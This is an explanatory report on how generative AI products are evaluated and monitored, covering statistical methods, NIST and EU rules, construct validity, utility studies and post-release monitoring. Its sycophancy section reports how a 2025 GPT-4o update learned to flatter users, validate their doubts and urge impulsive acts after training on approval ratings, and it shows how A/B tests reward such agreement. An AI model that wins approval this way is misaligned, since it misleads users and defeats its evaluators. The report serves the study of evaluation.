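where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2.2. When the assumptions held, this approach gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. It makes more assumptions about the data than a plain average does, though evaluators can check some of them.

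The method can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. These averages don't show that the models' results were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, or that some table questions were much harder for them than others.

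If housing officials wrote the city's 200 questions, the "similar questions" that generalized accuracy describes are other questions that officials might write. Residents may misspell words, leave out facts or ask about two problems at once, and no formula can correct for questions that the test left out.

### What is binding

None of the NIST documents obliges a company to test anything.

| Document | Stage | Legal force |
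|---|---|---|
| TEVV-Athlon (AI 200-2) | Public draft, August 2026 | None |
| Benchmark practices (AI 800-2) | Public draft, January 2026 | None |
| Statistical models (AI 800-3) | Published February 2026 | None |
| TEVV standard ("zero draft") | Outline, July 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems |

A zero draft is a text that NIST prepares with public input and then hands to a standards committee. Dunietz reports in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST initially offered four topics and took up two: TEVV, and public documentation of models and datasets. By August 2026, NIST had published a draft of the documentation text but still listed the TEVV text as an outline.

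The TEVV text is still far from being an international standard. NIST plans to send it to the American committee on AI standards, which may propose it to the international one, ISO/IEC's SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members can change the text, and NIST will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Even the finished standard would be a framework without detailed test methods. Companies could ignore it unless a law or contract required them to follow it, and the same is true of ISO/IEC 42001 and of ISO/IEC 42119-8, the testing standard that Singapore has proposed.

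Unlike NIST's draft, the EU AI Act is law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, roughly the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, must state its accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. A European city's version of the housing-aid assistant would probably count as high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The city might argue that choosing whose file to review first is not the same as assessing eligibility.

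The Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness. A provider could declare that its assistant is 92% accurate on a test of its own design, and a regulator would have to decide whether 92% is appropriate for rent support. The Act is still stricter than a voluntary framework because the provider must disclose the figure to its customers and the regulator can reject it.

More detail should come from European technical standards, which the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Companies don't have to use them, but once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards ran late, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing in November 2025 to delay the duties for high-risk systems. The delay became law in July 2026, as The National Law Review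 reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

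## Two academic proposals: defining concepts and measuring user outcomes

The EU AI Act lets providers choose which metrics they declare, but even a correctly calculated metric may not measure the quality it is named after. Two groups of researchers see this problem, a failure of construct validity, as a central weakness of AI evaluation. One group wants evaluators to define a quality in detail before measuring it. The other wants them to measure changes in what users can do instead of judging a product by its outputs.

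### From a disputed idea to a number

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of work. They adapt a four-level framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001.

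| Level | What it is | For language that demeans social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a term | Any group, and any idea of what demeans it |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, with a list of things to observe | Chosen groups and a fixed list of language patterns |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures and tools that produce the numbers | Instructions for annotators, or a classifier, and a rule for combining results |
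| Measurements | The numbers | A count for each reply |

In the paper's example, the evaluators choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They start from a definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations and threats to people's security or dignity. This definition is too vague for them to count instances, so they look for specific patterns in research from fields such as sociolinguistics. These patterns include equating a group with animals, objects or a disease, and calling for people to treat a group like animals.

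Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in a reply. Suppose the housing-aid assistant wrote that applicants over 40 are "a plague on the system" and "dead weight". The reply compares them once to a disease and once to an object, so it scores 2.

The evaluators decide how to find the patterns only after that. Sociolinguists are good at recognising the patterns, members of the groups know how such language affects them, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to expose disagreements.

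The evaluators also have to choose which replies to score. Replies from ordinary use show how often a typical user meets demeaning language, while replies to deliberate attacks help engineers develop defences. Before release, there are no replies from ordinary use, and borrowing users' messages from another product doesn't fully solve this, because what people type depends on the product's previous replies.

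The framework's main benefit is that it separates arguments about the definition from arguments about the tools. Suppose the assistant tells a disabled resident, "People in your situation usually find forms too hard, so ask a relative." The reply matches none of the patterns, so it scores 0, though she may well find it demeaning. A better classifier would not settle whether the reply should count as demeaning. Residents can argue for a wider definition without knowing how a classifier works, but only if the city has written its definition down.

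Adding up the counts is also a choice. A reply that compares people to objects twice scores 2, and a reply that calls once for treating people like animals scores 1, although most people would probably consider the second reply worse.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to interpret it. They might disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

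### Similar toxicity scores, different qualities

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran five older models on four safety benchmarks in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*. The results for two of them show how much the choice of metric matters.

| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies to toxic text openings, according to Perspective API | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Successful harmful requests on HarmBench | 3.5% | 89.0% |

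Perspective API measures rudeness, while HarmBench tests whether a model will carry out a harmful request, so polite instructions for hurting somebody could pass the first test and fail the second. A team that looked only at the first row would consider the models equally safe.

The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so Gugg and colleagues had all four benchmarks' classifiers judge the same replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

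κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was below 0.2 in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the highest was 0.384.

These figures look worse than they are if one classifier flags far more replies than another. Suppose one flags 250 of 1,000 replies and another flags five, all of them among the 250. The classifiers agree on 75.5% of the replies, but they would agree on 74.75% by chance, so kappa is only 0.03. Two classifiers with a low kappa therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, but a team can't swap one for the other and keep the same threshold.

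A metric can also lose its meaning when the task changes. When Gugg and colleagues asked the models to summarise harmful instructions instead of answering them, GPT-3.5's refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 92% to 37.5%. They interpret such changes as an increase in harmful output, but part of the apparent increase probably comes from using refusals to measure harm. Their prompt told the models only to summarise the intent of the request, and a summary such as "the user wants to know how to make a weapon" is not a refusal but would give little help to someone making one.

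Perspective API has used more than one definition of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. The instructions for labelling the training data required only one of these conditions.

The company also retrained the classifier without giving users fixed versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity benchmark also changed. The classifier processes only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult at the end of one of the assistant's longer replies.

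Perspective API closes at the end of December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues advise using human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers. A language model could also replace it, but *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) warns that LLM hate-speech classifiers can apply different standards to sentences that differ only in the group they name.

### Seven checks on a metric

Wallach and colleagues recommend checking both the definition and the instruments in seven ways.

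| Check | Question | Example for demeaning language |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list of patterns leaves out slurs |
| Content validity | Does it cover the right things and combine them correctly? | Disabled people object that the list omits calling them "inspirational" |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same or a similar concept? | Annotators' counts match those of a classifier trained on the same patterns |
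| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | Text that is merely negative doesn't get a high score |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it confirm what people already know about the concept? | The scores confirm that demeaning text is a common source of complaints |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things outside the measure? | High scores predict that the user's message mentioned one of the groups |
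| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | A filter based on the scores blocks text that a disabled user wanted for an essay about her own life |

The low agreement Gugg and colleagues found among their four classifiers is a problem of convergent validity. But the classifiers use different definitions, so low agreement doesn't show whether any of them is inaccurate by its own definition. Some models' mathematics scores had poor discriminant validity because they were related to how often particular numbers appeared in the models' training data, which should have nothing to do with skill at mathematical reasoning.

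Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say exactly how much validity is enough, though they want stronger evidence when the stakes are high. They concede that adopting the framework will take a lot of work, and that better measurement doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. The paper is an argument with worked examples, and it doesn't test whether teams that follow the framework release safer products. For a small team, writing down the definition and showing it to the people it concerns before building the test may be the most useful part of the framework and the part that takes the least work.

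*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Wallach also co-wrote, sets three conditions for a mature science of evaluation. First, metrics must reflect real-world performance, which requires monitoring after release as well as testing before it. For example, reports of side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Second, researchers must keep refining their metrics, as the car industry did when it moved from blaming drivers to testing how well cars protect people in a crash, and later extended the tests to pedestrians and cyclists. Third, evaluation needs institutions with money and shared standards, such as the US agencies that oversee medicines and road safety. The comparison with medicines is helpful but imperfect, because a vendor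 can replace a language model within months, while a medicine's formula stays the same after approval.

### Measuring the change in what people can do

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that evaluators should go beyond realistic tests and measure utility, meaning how much using an AI system changes a person's ability to reach a goal. They say current evaluations fail in three recurring ways.

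Proxy displacement means treating a convenient measure as if it were the quality that matters. For example, developers often judge coding assistants by whether their code passes its tests, but the usual tests don't check security. In one study, about 40% of the code that GitHub's Copilot wrote had a known type of security weakness.

Temporal collapse means mistaking good results at one moment for lasting ability. After ChatGPT appeared, students completed more of their take-home assignments, but that doesn't show they could do the same work in class without ChatGPT.

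Distributional concealment occurs when an average hides harm to a particular group. SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords, allegedly ignored the protection that housing vouchers give landlords and gave Black and Hispanic applicants lower scores. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop, for five years, issuing automatic "approve" or "decline" recommendations for voucher holders in certain cases.

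Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before)

where *C* is a person's capability, a list of measures such as the quality of their decisions and how much they remember. Each result applies to a particular user, goal, setting and time. Evaluators can combine the measures into a weighted score, but the authors warn that doing so can hide harm too.

The "before" value can be the person's ability before they first used the system, or their unaided ability at the time of the later test. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the city tests how well its caseworkers recognise urgent files.

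| When tested | Urgent files recognised |
|---|---|
| Before the assistant's launch | 80% |
| Six months later, with the assistant | 90% |
| Six months later, without it | 72% |

The assistant adds 18 points to the caseworkers' unaided performance on the same day, but only ten to their performance before the launch. The other eight points make up for skill that the caseworkers lost in the meantime. If the city used only the same-day baseline, further loss of skill would make the assistant look more useful.

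The earlier baseline also has a weakness, because other things may change over six months. If caseworkers at an office without the assistant improved from 80% to 84% over that time, the gain with the assistant shrinks to 6 points and the loss of unaided skill grows to 12 points. The city therefore needs a comparison group as well as a baseline.

### The DevAssist rollout

Mondal and Bhardwaj turn the formula into a procedure called SCU-GenEval, short for Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation. They illustrate it with an invented company that is deciding whether to give DevAssist, an invented coding assistant, to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a pass@k score of 89% and says that engineers finish tasks 32% faster. On that evidence, a conventional evaluation would recommend going ahead. SCU-GenEval adds four stages:

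1. Stakeholders and goals: the company lists the people the product affects and what each group wants. Here they are senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the finished software.
2. Constructs and indicators: it decides which abilities and outcomes matter to each group and how to measure them. They include speed of work, learning, security, teamwork and users' trust, none of which pass@k measures directly.
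3. Mechanisms of change: it predicts how the product might alter those abilities over time. For example, junior engineers may lose skills they no longer practise, or people may accept the assistant's suggestions without checking them.
4. Utility measurement: it compares people alone, the AI alone and the two together, follows them over time and reports each group separately. It also checks the logs for the predicted mechanisms and keeps records that outsiders can use to repeat the analysis.

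In the example, utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. A company with these results might give DevAssist only to senior engineers and require extra security checks on their code. The numbers are invented and have no natural unit. They illustrate the kind of decision the method could support, but they are not evidence that real coding assistants have these effects.

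For the housing-aid assistant, the first stage would separate residents from caseworkers, and would probably also separate residents who are comfortable with online forms from those who aren't. The main outcome for residents could be whether those who qualify for rent support submit a complete application. By that measure, an accurate answer would still count as a failure if the resident then gave up.

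### Do the cases support the argument?

Mondal and Bhardwaj say their cases show that the gap between benchmarks and real usefulness is systematic. The paper gives the number of cases as 28 in its abstract, 25 in a later section and 24 in the caption of a table that lists 28. These discrepancies mostly come from careless editing, but the evidence has more serious problems.

About half of the cases don't involve language models. They include COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and the Epic sepsis model, which warns hospitals about a dangerous reaction to infection. These cases support the point that a good score can conceal a bad outcome, but they give little evidence of how often this happens with LLM products. The paper also contradicts itself about the sepsis model. Its introduction says the model missed 67% of cases, but the table says outside testing found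 "high or reasonable" performance.

The evidence for temporal collapse is particularly thin. For ChatGPT and assignments, the table reports a concern that the gains won't carry over to unaided work, and for AI summaries, it reports that they "plausibly" weaken memory. For coding assistants, it reports an association between heavy reliance and weaker unaided problem-solving, which could also arise if weaker programmers rely on assistants more.

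The paper selects cases in which measurement had gone wrong. A fair estimate of how often benchmarks mislead would also need to include products that scored well and then helped people. The cases do show that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee usefulness, which is the more modest claim the paper makes near the end.

### Slow studies and fast-changing models

An outcome study can take longer than a model stays in use. If 60% of eligible residents complete an application without the assistant and 66% with it, the city would need about 1,000 residents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred residents at one district office would probably miss it, and the vendor might replace the model before the city had recruited enough people.

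Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that such studies are expensive and propose three tools to make them practical. The first is a standard protocol that fixes the outcomes, comparisons and timetable before release, so that organisations can pool their results. The second is simulated users, such as a junior developer working to a deadline, and the third is a set of cheap proxy metrics for particular kinds of user. In the DevAssist example, nine days of simulation predict a 23% drop in junior engineers' unaided skill, a result that would otherwise take a year-long study.

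That figure is invented too, and a simulated junior engineer may not forget things as a real one does. The paper calls this the sharpest objection to its proposal. It replies that evaluators must first calibrate simulators against data from real deployments and must never approve a product on simulations alone. The restriction is sensible, but it brings back some of the delay, because somebody still has to run the slow studies. A simulator calibrated on one model may also make poor predictions about the next.

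Their reply on cost is better. They argue that the cost of an evaluation should be compared with the harm it could prevent. This is convincing for rent support, where a family could lose its home, but less so for a product that suggests recipes. They acknowledge that benchmarks remain useful for rapid development and low-stakes comparisons.

The findings of a slow study may also still hold after the model it tested is replaced. Whether caseworkers stop reading files once they see a recommendation probably depends more on their workload and the design of the screen than on the model's version. The city could study that over a year and retest the model on facts such as the $52,000 income limit after every update. Monitoring after release would also help, though Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that it finds harm only after people have suffered it.

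### Trustworthiness metrics for a digital textbook

In *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (August 2026), Coscia, Duwal and colleagues tried to fit general trustworthiness metrics to one product, a digital textbook that asks students to summarise each page. If a summary isn't good enough, a chatbot discusses the passage with the student and then gives advice on revising the summary.

The researchers worked with learning engineers, who are data scientists who build educational software. Three helped choose the metrics, a fourth joined them to design the displays, and all four then took part in a trial with eight others. The trial used real students' conversations, but no students or teachers helped decide what trustworthy advice meant.

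The group began with 27 measures, 18 of them from TrustLLM, and ended with 20, organized into five metrics: truthfulness, diplomacy, disposition, learning methods and response quality. TrustLLM's eight dimensions changed considerably in this process.

| TrustLLM dimension | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The group kept it, but compared claims with the textbook passage |
| Fairness | It became part of "disposition", which covers staying on the student's topic and giving specific feedback |
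| Machine ethics | Only emotional awareness survived, as part of "diplomacy" |
| Safety, robustness and privacy | The group dropped them as separate dimensions |
| Transparency and accountability | The group left them out because TrustLLM had no measures for them |

The engineers thought that privacy and robustness mattered more when choosing a model than when writing prompts for it, and that safety was less pressing because the students were adults. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out the three dimensions when comparing prompts, but not when deciding whether to release the textbook.

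Some of the remaining names are misleading. The "hallucination" measure flags any claim that the passage neither supports nor contradicts, so it tests groundedness. The measures that grew out of fairness no longer compare groups, so the chatbot could do well on all of them while giving worse advice to students who aren't native English speakers. Wallach and colleagues' check of content validity should reveal this problem if the evaluators ask some of those students.

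In the trial, 12 engineers chose between paired replies to 30 student conversations. The replies came from five prompts, and each engineer saw the metrics for half of the pairs. Agreement between the engineers, corrected for chance, was 0.40 without the metrics and 0.49 with them. Both figures are below 0.67, the usual minimum for reliable ratings. The increase might reflect better judgement, but the engineers would also agree more if they were all following the same red and green marks.

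The prompt that won the most comparisons also had the most violations. With the metrics hidden, the engineers chose its replies 50 times, compared with 38 for the prompt with the fewest violations. With the metrics visible, the two prompts tied at 43. The engineers also had a rubric, whose most important rule prohibited replies containing sentences a student could copy into the summary. Several found that it conflicted with the metrics, and 10 of the 12 usually looked at the metrics last, if at all.

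Coscia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that measured and perceived trustworthiness can differ, so a good score doesn't guarantee that users will rely on a system. They add that their metrics don't represent how much the engineers or students trust the chatbot. The engineers also had to decide whether to trust the metrics. One disagreed with how the metric for Socratic teaching (guiding students with questions) worked and stopped relying on it. Another said that a single wrong example could destroy confidence in a metric.

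The trial can't show whether the engineers or the metrics were better at identifying good advice, because it didn't measure what students did with the advice. The textbook already scores summaries automatically, so the researchers could give each student advice from one of the two prompts, chosen at random, and compare the scores of the revised summaries. The researchers could then compare the summaries the same students wrote for a later chapter without the chatbot's help, to see whether the students had learned anything lasting.

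## Two released chatbots whose faults testing missed

The engineers in the textbook trial sometimes had to choose between the metrics and their own opinion of a reply. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The metrics were good, but some of the company's expert testers had doubts. OpenAI relied on the metrics and released the update, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic.

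### The GPT-4o update

The company published two accounts of what went wrong. The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving |
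| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be dangerous for people's mental health.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their replies on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,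 OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets without users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given the new version with results from users who keep the old one. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it.

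Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls vibe checks. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but hadn't explicitly told these testers to look for it.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy either. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than users who wanted praise.

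### How an A/B test can favour the worse version

Suppose the city A/B tests two versions of the housing-aid assistant, with 10,000 conversations each, and every resident rates the reply. In 9,000 of each version's conversations, the resident has the facts right, and both versions get a thumbs-up 80% of the time. In the other 1,000, the resident believes something false, for example that the city will correct a mistaken refusal without an appeal. These residents give a thumbs-up to 40% of replies that correct them and 90% of replies that agree with them.

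| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs it corrects | 900 | 300 |
| False beliefs it agrees with | 100 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up from these 1,000 residents | 450 | 750 |
| Thumbs-up from the other 9,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Overall approval | 76.5% | 79.5% |

The new version scores three points higher, a difference far too large to be chance in a test of this size. But it also leaves 600 more residents with a false belief, and some of them may miss the 30-day deadline for appeals. A larger test would only make the city more confident in choosing the new version, which is the wrong choice.

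OpenAI's A/B test was also weak because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure, so the A/B result was not independent evidence that the training had worked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate a model, so that its replies seem better without improving.

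### A rule that would have stopped the release

OpenAI has said that it had to decide at the end whether to hold back an update with good scores because of some testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

A pass mark for sycophancy would have helped only if OpenAI had already had a test for it. Given what the company knew at the time, this final decision was the step where a different rule could have stopped the release. The rule could have required an unexplained concern from expert testers to delay release until somebody had investigated it. The testers could then have written prompts based on whatever bothered them and compared the old and new versions' replies. Even if they had needed a week, users would have lost little by waiting for what OpenAI expected to be a fairly subtle update.

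The case for this rule benefits from hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they object to nearly every update, the rule would cause constant delays, and managers would soon look for ways around it. A time limit on each investigation would shorten the delays, but somebody would still have to decide what to do if the investigation found nothing.

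OpenAI went further than this in its promises. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- let volunteers try some updates before general release;
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision;
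- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises address the right failures, particularly the first, which lets experts' concerns override good metrics. But OpenAI made the promises within days of the rollback, so its accounts can't show whether they worked. The promises also leave OpenAI to judge when a qualitative concern is serious enough to block a release.

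### Wrong answers about voting

Sycophancy is hard to define, but an answer about where or when to vote is usually easy to check. States United, an American organisation that studied election answers from AI products, found that accuracy had improved but that the products often relied on crowdsourced websites instead of official ones and left out information that voters needed. A test that checked only whether each statement was true would have missed both problems.

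Anthropic tested its Claude models on election-related prompts before the US midterms of November 2026. The company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports that two models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests that Claude should refuse and half legitimate ones that it should help with. In a separate test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, the same models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

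Those results are good, but they don't show whether the answers were correct. A chatbot can respond appropriately to a question about registration by trying to help, yet still give last year's deadline. It can also search the web but rely on a poor source, as the products States United studied often did. As with GPT-4o, the published tests measured only something close to the quality that mattered.

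Other tests of election answers need similar care. ISD, a research organisation, collected 2,400 prompts and responses, 400 for each model, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026). It chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change, or because the way they ran elections had a history of controversy. This is a sensible way to find faults, but error rates in those states may be higher than they are nationally.

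### Testing through a different interface from the users'

An election test can also mislead if it doesn't use the product as voters do. A developer interface, or API, lets other software send text to a model and receive its reply. Companies use it to build their own products, and researchers like it because they can send thousands of questions automatically. But an API doesn't include everything the vendor's website adds to the same model.

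A system prompt on Claude.ai, Anthropic's website, instructs Claude on political neutrality in every conversation. When users ask about registration, polling places or election dates, the site also shows a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Claude would have neither the prompt nor the banner through the API, and it would search the web only if the developer had enabled that feature. Anyone who tests Claude's election answers through the API is therefore testing a different application from the one on the website.

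A small test can't show how much the missing safeguards matter. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions through each interface and finds 33 wrong answers through the API and 25 on the website. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 21 percentage points, so the safeguards might have no effect or might prevent more than half of the errors. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and comparing the answers pair by pair would give a clearer result.

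Some safeguards may not change the text of a reply. On Claude.ai, a banner beside the reply points to a better source, and some voters will follow it. A wrong deadline would therefore do less harm there than through the API, but a tester who grades only the text would count the two errors the same. To measure the difference, the tester would have to watch what voters do next.

According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now includes Democracy Works' data on deadlines and polling places directly in its replies. Democracy Works, which also runs TurboVote, compiles the data with state and local officials and watches for changes throughout the election period. Tests of OpenAI's models through an API might not include this data.

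An API test is still useful for assessing apps built on the API. In 2024, Meta dismissed an election test by the news organisation Proof News as "meaningless" because it had used APIs, and said that the public wouldn't use the Llama 2 model tested to ask about elections. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Proof News pointed out that many developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may be using the models without knowing it.

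The city is one of those developers. It rents its model through an API, so the safeguards on the vendor's website won't protect its residents. API results are therefore a better guide than website results when the city is choosing a model. Once it has built the assistant, however, it should test through the chat window that residents use, with its own system prompt, documents and filters in place.

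### What thumbs-up ratings fail to detect

After a product is released, users' ratings are usually the easiest evidence to collect. They misled OpenAI because some users liked the fault. They can also mislead when users are satisfied but haven't achieved what they set out to do.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that stores each conversation along with the user's goal and whether they achieved it. In a pilot, participants rated their conversations 4.19 out of five on average, yet reported failing at 23.1% of their tasks. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with only one, so a team that treated long conversations as a sign of interest would have been misled. Asking users about their task is better than asking about their satisfaction, but they still can't report errors they haven't noticed.

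Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed product whose quality was 34% according to its ratings, but an estimated 83% after correction for this bias. Such a gap could arise if, for example, 8,300 of 10,000 replies were good, and users rated 1% of the good replies and 9.5% of the bad ones. The team would then receive 83 good ratings and about 162 bad ones, so only 34% of the ratings would be good even though 83% of the replies were.

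In that example the ratings make the product look too bad, whereas the *MonitrLLM* participants gave ratings that were better than their results. A team therefore can't correct its ratings by always adjusting them in the same direction. It can still use them to find conversations worth reading, especially if users can add a comment or report a specific mistake.

### Sampling and grading live conversations

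A team can grade a random sample of conversations itself, using experts, an LLM judge or both, so that it doesn't have to rely on whoever chooses to leave a rating. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports such an audit of a product that examines students by chat and grades them during the conversation.

The researchers asked Claude Fable 5, a model from a different family from the product's, to grade transcripts of 41 exam attempts by the product's grading rules. They cut off each transcript before the original grade appeared. One attempt had no original grade. Of the other 40, the product had given the top grade to 20, and Claude Fable 5 gave it to only 2.

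That difference could have come from the choice of model or from the grading method, since the judge read each finished transcript while the product had built up its grade turn by turn. To find out which, the researchers repeated the exercise using GPT-5.2, the model inside the product, as the judge. Both judges agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time, and the researchers concluded that the grading method was responsible. The product seems to have given students too much credit for answers they reached only after detailed follow-up questions.

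Forty attempts is a small sample, and a stricter judge isn't necessarily more accurate. But the audit found a large, systematic difference and traced it to one part of the product, which a score alone wouldn't have identified. Users probably wouldn't have reported it, because few students complain that their grade is too high.

A purely random sample can miss a topic that few people ask about. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. A random sample of 200 US conversations would have included about one. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share had risen above 5% by Election Day, when a sample of the same size would have included, on average, more than ten.

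It is better to sample important topics separately, before demand for them rises. Every week, the city could grade 50 conversations about appeals, even if few residents ask about them, along with a random sample of all other conversations.

### Alerts when a metric changes

Regular grading lets a team set an alert, a metric level that triggers an investigation. Suppose the city grades 200 random conversations a week, and about 4% of replies normally contain an error. It would expect about eight errors a week, but chance will produce more in some weeks and fewer in others.

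If the city investigates whenever it finds 14 or more errors, it will get a false alarm about one week in 32. If the true error rate doubles to 8%, the alert has about a 74% chance of going off in the first week. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but delay the discovery of real problems. One confirmed case of a wrong appeal deadline is enough reason to look for the cause, even if the total is below 14.

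An alert can also go off when the product hasn't changed. Suppose a chatbot gets 14% of election questions wrong and 4% of all other questions. If election questions rise from 0.5% of conversations to 5%, its overall error rate rises from 4.05% to 4.5% because more people are asking the questions it was always bad at. Tracking each topic separately would reveal the weakness earlier, before most voters need the answers.

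The change may be in the judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rechecking an LLM judge whenever the provider updates its model. After an alert, the city could have the judge regrade old conversations that caseworkers have graded. If its grades for those conversations have also become harsher, the problem is probably with the judge.

### Limited release, rollback and retesting

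In a limited release, a company offers a new version to a small share of users and expands it in stages if nothing goes wrong. This reduces how many people a fault can affect. But OpenAI's A/B test was a kind of limited release, and the update passed. Releasing in stages helps only if the team looks for the right faults at each stage and has decided what would make it stop the release.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI completed the release in two days. OpenAI recognised the fault by the third or fourth day, so a slower release might have kept the update from many of those users. But a smaller group would have produced fewer complaints, and OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the fault. Reading a sample of the early users' conversations would have partly made up for having fewer complaints.

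Rollback means returning to an earlier version. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which was quick but only reduced the problem, and then restored the old model. It could do this because it still had the old model and controlled the service. The city might not control its service, and its vendor might have already withdrawn the old version. In that case the city needs a simpler fallback, such as switching off the assistant and displaying the housing office's phone number.

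Restoring the old version also doesn't undo what the faulty one has done. Its recommendations would still be in the caseworkers' queue, and residents would still believe its wrong answers. If the city records which version produced each reply, it can find and contact the people affected.

The best time to catch a fault in a new version is before it reaches anyone, by repeating the relevant tests whenever part of the product changes. The team can do this only if it knows about the change. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it did not announce the April one in advance because it expected the effect to be small. A vendor could also change a rented model without advance notice. The city could protect itself by asking the assistant the same 50 questions every morning and investigating any unexpected change in the answers.

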